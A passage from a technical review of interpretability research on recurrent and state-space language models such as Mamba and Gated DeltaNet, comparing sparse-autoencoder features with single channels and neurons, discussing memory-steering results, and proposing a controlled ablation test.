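In Gated DeltaNet, the special features work no better than the dominant pattern in the rebuilt memory, which isn't a dictionary feature. A useful further test would be to take the largest outer product of the real memory, without an autoencoder. If that did equally well, the 92.4% would be evidence about how Gated DeltaNet stores recent tokens, not about learned features. The case for this kind of dictionary is stronger in Mamba-2, where the special features have a clear advantage.

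### Predicting the change in a token's score

Suppose an experimenter adds a small outer product, with key part p and value part r, to the memory. Young derived a formula for how much this changes the score of a particular next token some way further on:

change in score ≈ G · (p·q) · (r·u)

Here q is the query that reads the memory at the later token, and u is the direction that raises the chosen token's score. G is the product of the decay factors in between, possibly with a further correction. If the memory keeps 0.9 of its content over each of five tokens, G is 0.59. With p·q = 2 and r·u = 0.5, the score should rise by 0.59. (Young's equations swap the key and value parts in places, and this version follows the order in the update rule.)

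The formula leaves out the erasing step, but this omission matters little as long as later keys are nearly perpendicular to p. It also treats later layers as only rescaling the signal.

Young reports a median R² of 0.98 for the main head, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Young describes this in the main text as a prediction without fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, G includes a number fitted separately for each combination of prompt, feature and token. Fitting so many numbers makes a high R² easy to get, and the result may show little more than that a larger edit has a proportionally larger effect.

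A stricter test used the formula to choose the value part in advance for a given token. Over 2,000 trials, the token's score moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time, but the formula predicted the size of the change poorly. The predicted and measured sizes had a correlation of only 0.16, and R² was −0.06, slightly worse than guessing the average. The formula had fitted the smaller Qwen well, but its R² was −0.07 on Mamba-2 and −0.05 on the 4B Qwen model.

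### Editing the memory during generation

In one experiment, Young wrote a chosen direction into the memory at three consecutive tokens, at three times the size of the model's own write. The target words, which the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, appeared within the next 20 tokens in all 300 trials, compared with a third of trials without the edit.

The trials used only 30 prompts, and the success rates were exact thirds, which suggests that many trials were near-copies. The edit never worked for targets that initially ranked below about 10,000th, and doubling its size made it less effective. More importantly, the direction came from the model's output matrices, not from the dictionary, so the result shows that writing to one head's memory can change the text but is not evidence for the learned features.

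On Mamba-2 the same edit had no effect in 3,600 trials.

Edits that used learned features had weaker results. For one feature, Young identified the word whose probability fell most when the feature's writes were deleted, then measured that fall at 150 positions. The median fall was 0.116 nats, or about 11%. Some fall was to be expected because Young chose the word that fell most, and the word was already very unlikely, with a median rank of about 68,000 before the deletion. Adding the feature at 150 positions where it was normally inactive had no significant effect.

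The best result came from Qwen3.5-4B, where Young strengthened the features that were most active at sentence boundaries:

| Edit | Line breaks per 400 tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 16.8 |
| Boundary features, 5 times | 11.2 |
| Boundary features, 10 times | 13.4 |
| Random features, 10 times | 19.0 |

The random features moved the count the other way, so the drop in line breaks isn't just general disruption. It is less clear why strengthening boundary features produces fewer line breaks. A similar attempt with proper-noun features in a different head left the share of capitalised words unchanged at about 8.6%.

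### Why a better reconstruction didn't bring a better replacement

The dictionary for the 4B model rebuilt that model's memory with about a quarter of the error of the 0.8B model's dictionary, but its features beat deletion only 48% of the time. The errors aren't strictly comparable, because the two memories may differ in scale. A comparison within the 0.8B model is cleaner. Building each feature from two outer products instead of one lowered the reconstruction error by 3.1%, but perplexity was almost unchanged when the features replaced the model's writes (20.36, against 20.35 with the simpler features).

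Young attributes the 4B failure to the dictionary being trained to rebuild everything in the memory but tested on a single write. If every token writes the same amount, the newest write makes up half of the total when the memory keeps half of its content at each step, but 1% after 100 writes when nothing decays.

DeltaNet is close to the second case. A single outer product accounts for 98% of the variance in its memory, and it combines the whole preceding text. The few aligned features match the model's writes almost perfectly, but replacing the writes with learned features still fails.

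A feature may have the wrong magnitude even when its direction is right. Suppose the memory holds 6 units of some pattern, of which the latest token wrote 1. Replacing that write with a feature of strength 6 overshoots it by 5, while deleting the write leaves an error of only 1. Scaling the feature to the size of the write would show whether this is the problem. Young instead proposes adding a term to the training objective that rewards alignment with the writes. The simplest version would train the dictionary on the writes themselves.

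### Other work on the recurrent state

Paulo and colleagues steered the states of Mamba and RWKV-5 in 2024, in a paper that *WriteSAE* cites. Young nevertheless presents the edit in *WriteSAE* as the first, to the author's knowledge, to steer this kind of memory in a state-space or hybrid recurrent layer. The new part is the form of the edit, an outer product written into one head.

Mamba-2's memory may still be steerable even though the edit on it failed. One of Wang and Reid's methods also failed almost every time. It swaps the amounts of two words' directions in the recurrent state, and it brought the new word into the top five in 1 of 335 trials. The steering method described earlier succeeded in most of the same trials with the same directions. Reversing the steering edit never succeeded and lowered the new word's rank in every trial. Wang and Reid's edits also covered far more of the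 model than Young's, which changed one head at three tokens. Their directions cover a layer's whole memory and don't have to be outer products, so steering doesn't seem to require that shape.

Wang and Reid also came close to building a dictionary for the state. They gave Mamba-2 a list of 80 words and broke down its recurrent state, as translated by their lens, into a small number of word directions. Near the end of the list, they could recover about 19 of the words the model had read. Unlike *WriteSAE*'s features, these directions come with labels, but the method can only find things that correspond to a single word.

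They then inserted a word into the state and asked the model to name it, supplying the beginning of a positive answer. Mamba-3 put the right word first in 49 of 101 trials and the Nemotron hybrid in 93 of 99, but Mamba-2 did so in 4 of 99 and the original Mamba in none. A model therefore can't always report what an experimenter has put into its memory.

No replication of *WriteSAE* or second sparse dictionary of recurrent states seems to have appeared. The nearest successor comes from work on compression. *SPARE* (2026), from November, collects the states of each head on sample texts, finds the few directions that account for most of their content, and stores only those:

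S ≈ Z·Pᵀ

P holds the chosen directions, which stay fixed, and Z holds the current amount of each. This resembles the experiment with rotated state modes suggested in the section on pruning. *SPARE* doesn't interpret the directions, but they would make a strong baseline for any future dictionary because they come from the memory without sparse training.

### Could single channels do the same job?

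The value part of a *WriteSAE* feature has one weight for each channel in the head. In a two-channel head, a feature with value part (1, 0) would write only to channel 1. The design allows this, so training the dictionary could have shown that single channels are enough. Young reports how closely the features match the model's writes but not how many channels each one uses. We could measure this for the existing Mamba-2 dictionary, without new training, by computing the effective number of channels from the previous section.

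A causal comparison would need a second dictionary in which each feature can write to only one channel but use any key. In the 2 × 2 example, this dictionary's best feature for the write would have the rows (3, 0) and (6, 0), so the query (1, 0) would read (3, 0) instead of (3, 1). If the restricted features beat deletion as often as the unrestricted ones, and did better than features restricted to one randomly rotated channel, that would support treating channels as the units of memory. Rebuilding a write that spans many channels would take many single-channel features, so the comparison should also count how many features each dictionary needs. It would also have to be repeated with several random seeds, because fewer than 1% of *WriteSAE*'s individual features recur from one training run to the next.

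## Which explains more, a channel or a learned feature?

No published study seems to have scored the channels of Mamba or RWKV against dictionary features on the same task. Two groups that compared Mamba's features with a transformer's decided early on not to study single units. *Towards Universality* cites transformer research in which neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Nagaraj and colleagues give the same reason for starting with sparse autoencoders. Neither group tested whether Mamba's channels do the same.

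The nearest thing to a comparison comes from finance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer Mamba on about 21 years of daily market data. They looked for signs of rising, falling and flat markets in each channel's timestep and in SAE features, and both signals were weak. In a typical channel they counted as selective, the type of market explained about 3% of the variation in the timestep. A classifier built on SAE features had an F1 score of 0.398, where 1 is perfect, while a simple classifier on the raw inputs scored 0.435. The timestep and SAE results are on different scales, so they don't show whether channels or features explain more.

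The study is more useful as a warning about label leakage. In an earlier version, the SAE features identified the type of market perfectly, but the model's inputs included three of the variables that defined the labels, and the model had been trained partly to predict those labels. When Roy and colleagues removed both those inputs and that training objective, the score fell to 0.398, compared with 0.364 for an SAE trained on a Mamba with random weights.

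The best guide is therefore research on transformers, which has compared dictionary features with neurons, the entries of the wide hidden vector inside a feed-forward block. A neuron in a model such as Llama can reasonably stand in for a Mamba channel after the gate. Both are the product of two numbers, one of which has passed through SiLU, and a full matrix then maps these products to the residual stream. But a neuron carries no state from one token to the next, so none of this evidence applies to what a channel keeps in its recurrent state.

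### How well does one description fit?

The best-known comparison favours features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. They picked 100 random features from a dictionary of about a million, and 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activity on new text. On average, its predictions were significantly better for the features. Opus also rated how well the text that activated each unit fitted a description, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match, and the features scored higher. The paper plots these scores but doesn't give averages.

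Most of the features weren't copies of neurons either. In a random sample, 82% of the features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

However, the features came from the residual stream, while the neurons came from inside feed-forward blocks. Training had also made the features sparse, with fewer than 300 of the million active on an average token. A rarely active unit may be easier to describe regardless of what it represents.

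Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to a fair comparison. They compared the neurons of a feed-forward layer with SAEs trained on the same layer's output, using a standard set of tests called SAEBench. They also tried keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token and setting the rest to zero. These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

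| Measure | SAE features | Neurons | Ten most active neurons | Neurons with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well a description predicts activity | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| How well a few units detect a concept | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| How well removing units separates two linked concepts | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Share of the layer's variance explained | 0.699 | 1 | 0.160 | 1 |

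Keeping only ten neurons per token closes most of the gap in the first row, so much of the SAE's advantage there may come from sparse activity rather than better directions. The same happened in Llama-3.1-8B. However, ten neurons explain only 16% of the layer's variance, far less than the SAE does.

Even neurons with random weights get a description score of 0.679, so a high score is poor evidence that a unit plays a meaningful role in the model unless an untrained model's score is reported for comparison.

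One of the researchers also judged 50 SAE features and 50 neurons without being told which were which. Nine features and eight neurons represented a concept, while 35 features and 36 neurons had no clear pattern. In a separate task, the rater recognised 86% of the neurons as neurons from the size and variability of their activations, so the judging wasn't completely blind. Overall, features seem somewhat easier to describe than neurons, but by less than Anthropic's comparison suggests.

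### Does the description predict what an intervention does?

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering the model with the feature at one typical strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was strongest where the model denied being more than an AI. If the feature caused these disclaimers, adding more of it should have produced more of them. Without steering, 87.5% of the answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. At a moderate strength, the model instead began to talk like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared.

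Testing features one at a time can also miss their combined effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 answers contained placeholder text instead of content. Random directions that distorted the residual stream equally had this effect in only 6 of 2,400 answers, so the size of the distortion doesn't explain the damage.

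Labels for neurons have the same weakness. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite Huang and colleagues, who found that even confident descriptions of neurons gave little information about the neurons' causal effects.

SAE features can still work well for steering if researchers choose them carefully. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, SAEs originally did worse than simple baselines. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched features in Gemma 2 with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". It discarded features with little influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of added weights, but prompting still worked better.

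So some features have effects that match their labels. The result doesn't show that a typical feature does, because the selection was strict and partly based on the features' effects. Neurons might also do better if researchers selected them the same way.

The third row of the Gemma table is the most direct evidence here for features. The experimenter removes the 20 units most related to one property, such as gender, to stop a classifier from using it to guess another, such as profession. SAE features scored about four times as high as neurons in Gemma, and 0.219 against 0.048 in Llama. Ye and colleagues warn that these scores are highly unstable, and the margin of error on Llama's SAE score is larger than the score itself. In a different test, editing SAE features or neurons almost never changed the intended fact about a person or place.

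Mamba also has directions that are easy to read but hard to use to change the model's answers. Wang and Reid could read intermediate ideas well from the recurrent state of Mamba-2, but one of their edits to these directions produced the intended answer on only 1 of 90 two-step questions. A similar edit in Mamba-3 worked on 19 of 90, compared with 1 for matched control directions.

### How few units does a behaviour need?

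This is where single units do best. At the research organisation Transluce, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and set the others to their averages. They then calculated

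faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

where m is the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one, with only the chosen units, none of them, or all of them at their normal values. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 with no units and 3.6 with the chosen units, the faithfulness is 0.9. In a second test, they averaged only the chosen units, which should bring m close to m_none if nothing important is missing.

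About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and the SAEs needed roughly the same number of units. Earlier studies had found that neurons did much worse than SAEs, partly because they used the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output, after the last matrix has mixed the neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units when they used the neurons themselves. They eliminated the remaining difference between neurons and SAEs with a better method for estimating each unit's effect.

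The hundredfold difference matters for Mamba, where the corresponding choice is between gated channels and residual coordinates. If an experiment finds that residual coordinates are uninformative, or that a behaviour needs hundreds of them, the result provides very little evidence about channels.

The comparison with SAEs still isn't quite even, because the neurons came from before the last matrix, while the SAEs took block outputs or the residual stream as input. Verb agreement is also a simple behaviour that might need few units of any kind.

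Arora and colleagues then studied a harder task, with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 questions of this kind, adjusting a single neuron switched most of the answers from the capital to the state.

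That is good evidence that a single neuron can have a specific role. But most of the 257 neurons are not among the 23, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

A small circuit can also be misleading. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights held at zero, whose neurons and residual coordinates often match natural concepts. A LessWrong post that replicated the main results, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, gives four lines of evidence that the method for finding circuits in such models misrepresents how the models work. It argues against judging circuits only by size and task performance. Mamba's training doesn't hold most of its weights at zero, so its channels may match natural concepts less often.

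### Is it the same unit when someone repeats the analysis?

The checkpoint, the file of trained weights, fixes each channel, so everyone who loads Mamba-130M gets the same channel 7 in layer 17. An SAE's features also depend on the random numbers that set its starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest strengths varied more across seeds than those trained with a sparsity penalty, even when equally sparse. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break down activations, but not a definitive list of what the model uses.

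The recurrent-state dictionaries in *WriteSAE* look even less stable, with under 1% of features matching across seeds at a cosine similarity above 0.9. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because each feature is an outer product, so the similarity of two features is the similarity of their key parts multiplied by that of their value parts. Two features whose parts both match at 0.94 would score 0.88 and fail. The number of features in each of two broad classes was steadier, varying by only 4% to 12%.

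Channels are clearly more repeatable than learned features, but repeatability alone doesn't show that a channel has a meaning. A randomly rotated coordinate is just as repeatable if the researcher saves the rotation. The choice of which channels matter can also vary, because two reasonable probes can select different units and pruning scores can change with the text.

The advantage also disappears if someone retrains the model, because channel 7 in one training run has no relation to channel 7 in the next. Gurnee and colleagues found few matching neurons in transformers trained from different seeds, while the features in *Towards Universality* matched fairly well across two such models. The two measures aren't equivalent, but the results suggest that features are the better unit for claims about Mamba models in general, and channels for claims about one checkpoint.

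### A fair test on one Mamba layer

Layer 17 of Mamba-130M would be a good place to start, because it accounts for most of the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence. The test would use the 1,536 gated channel values just before the layer's output projection. Intervening there leaves the layer's memory unchanged, and rotations are easy to apply.

1. Record these values on a large collection of text. Subtract each channel's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that no channel wins merely because its values are large.
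2. Build three sets of 1,536 units from the recordings: the channels, the coordinates after a random rotation, and the features of an SAE with 1,536 entries. Repeat the rotation and the SAE training with five seeds.
3. Choose several behaviours that have paired prompts, such as continuing a repeated sequence, verb agreement and closing a quotation. Using half of the prompts, rank the units in each set with the same estimate of their effect, and take the top ten for each behaviour.
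4. On the other half, move each group of ten units towards its average values, with changes of equal size for all three sets. Measure the damage to the chosen behaviour and to the others.

Equal numbers of units don't guarantee equal interventions. Let d be the change that an ablation makes to the gated channels, in their original scale, and W the output projection. The change to the residual stream is then dW, and the experimenter can bring it to a common length r by using

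d′ = d · r / |dW|

Suppose that ablating ten channels moves the residual stream by a distance of 2 and ablating ten features moves it by 5. Multiplying the second change by 0.4 gives both a length of 2. Setting the common length r to the smallest one being compared ensures that no ablation's effect is scaled up.

Matching the size of ablations matters especially in Mamba. Mohan and colleagues measured an average gradient sensitivity of 75.7 in Mamba and 17.6 in GPT-2, though both figures varied widely. A slightly larger ablation could therefore do much more damage, regardless of what the ablated units represent.

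For the SAE, the experimenter should subtract only the contributions of the ten chosen features from the activations, leaving in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Otherwise the ablation would also measure the SAE's reconstruction error.

An SAE with as many entries as channels has little room for features in superposition, so the test should also include a larger one, with 24,576 entries. The experimenter could compare it with the coordinates from 16 random rotations, which give the same number of candidates. There would still be fewer channels to choose from, but choosing the best candidate on one set of prompts and testing it on another should keep the result from depending on luck.

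Random ablations should use units that are active on the test prompts. Roy and colleagues found that ablating the active features in the last layer of their finance model raised its prediction error by 0.122, while ablating the same number of random features raised it by 0.00002. That layer's dictionary had only 67 active features, so most of the random features may have been inactive.

The behaviour may survive because the ablation missed some of the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that ablating a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs a feature, because the feature may still be there afterwards. The experimenter should train a new probe on the ablated activations. If the new probe can still detect the property, the test hasn't shown that the model can do without it.

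The experimenter could also score the same units on the other criteria. A language model could describe each unit from the ten passages that activate it most strongly, then use the description to predict the unit's activity on new text. Both sets should have the same number of units active per token. Repeating this on a Mamba with random weights would give the baseline. A second language model, given only the descriptions, could predict which behaviours each ablation will damage. To test repeatability, the experimenter could compare the chosen units across SAE seeds and text samples.

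If the channels do no better than the rotated coordinates, there is no reason to prefer them at this site. If they do better and match the SAE features, single channels are good units, and an SAE adds little. If the features beat the channels and the channels beat the rotated coordinates, that would suggest that the axes matter but a typical meaning spans several channels. If even the features do no better than the rotated coordinates, the layer may be the wrong place to look for those behaviours.

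A second version could test memory by changing the channels after the convolution and SiLU while holding Δ, B and C at their normal values, so that the change affects only the content each channel stores and passes on. For RWKV, version 4 would be the easiest model to test, using the gated averages just before the output matrix of a time-mixing block. The experimenter would have to train a new SAE on these averages, because the existing RWKV dictionaries cover only the residual stream of version 4 and the recurrent state of version 7.
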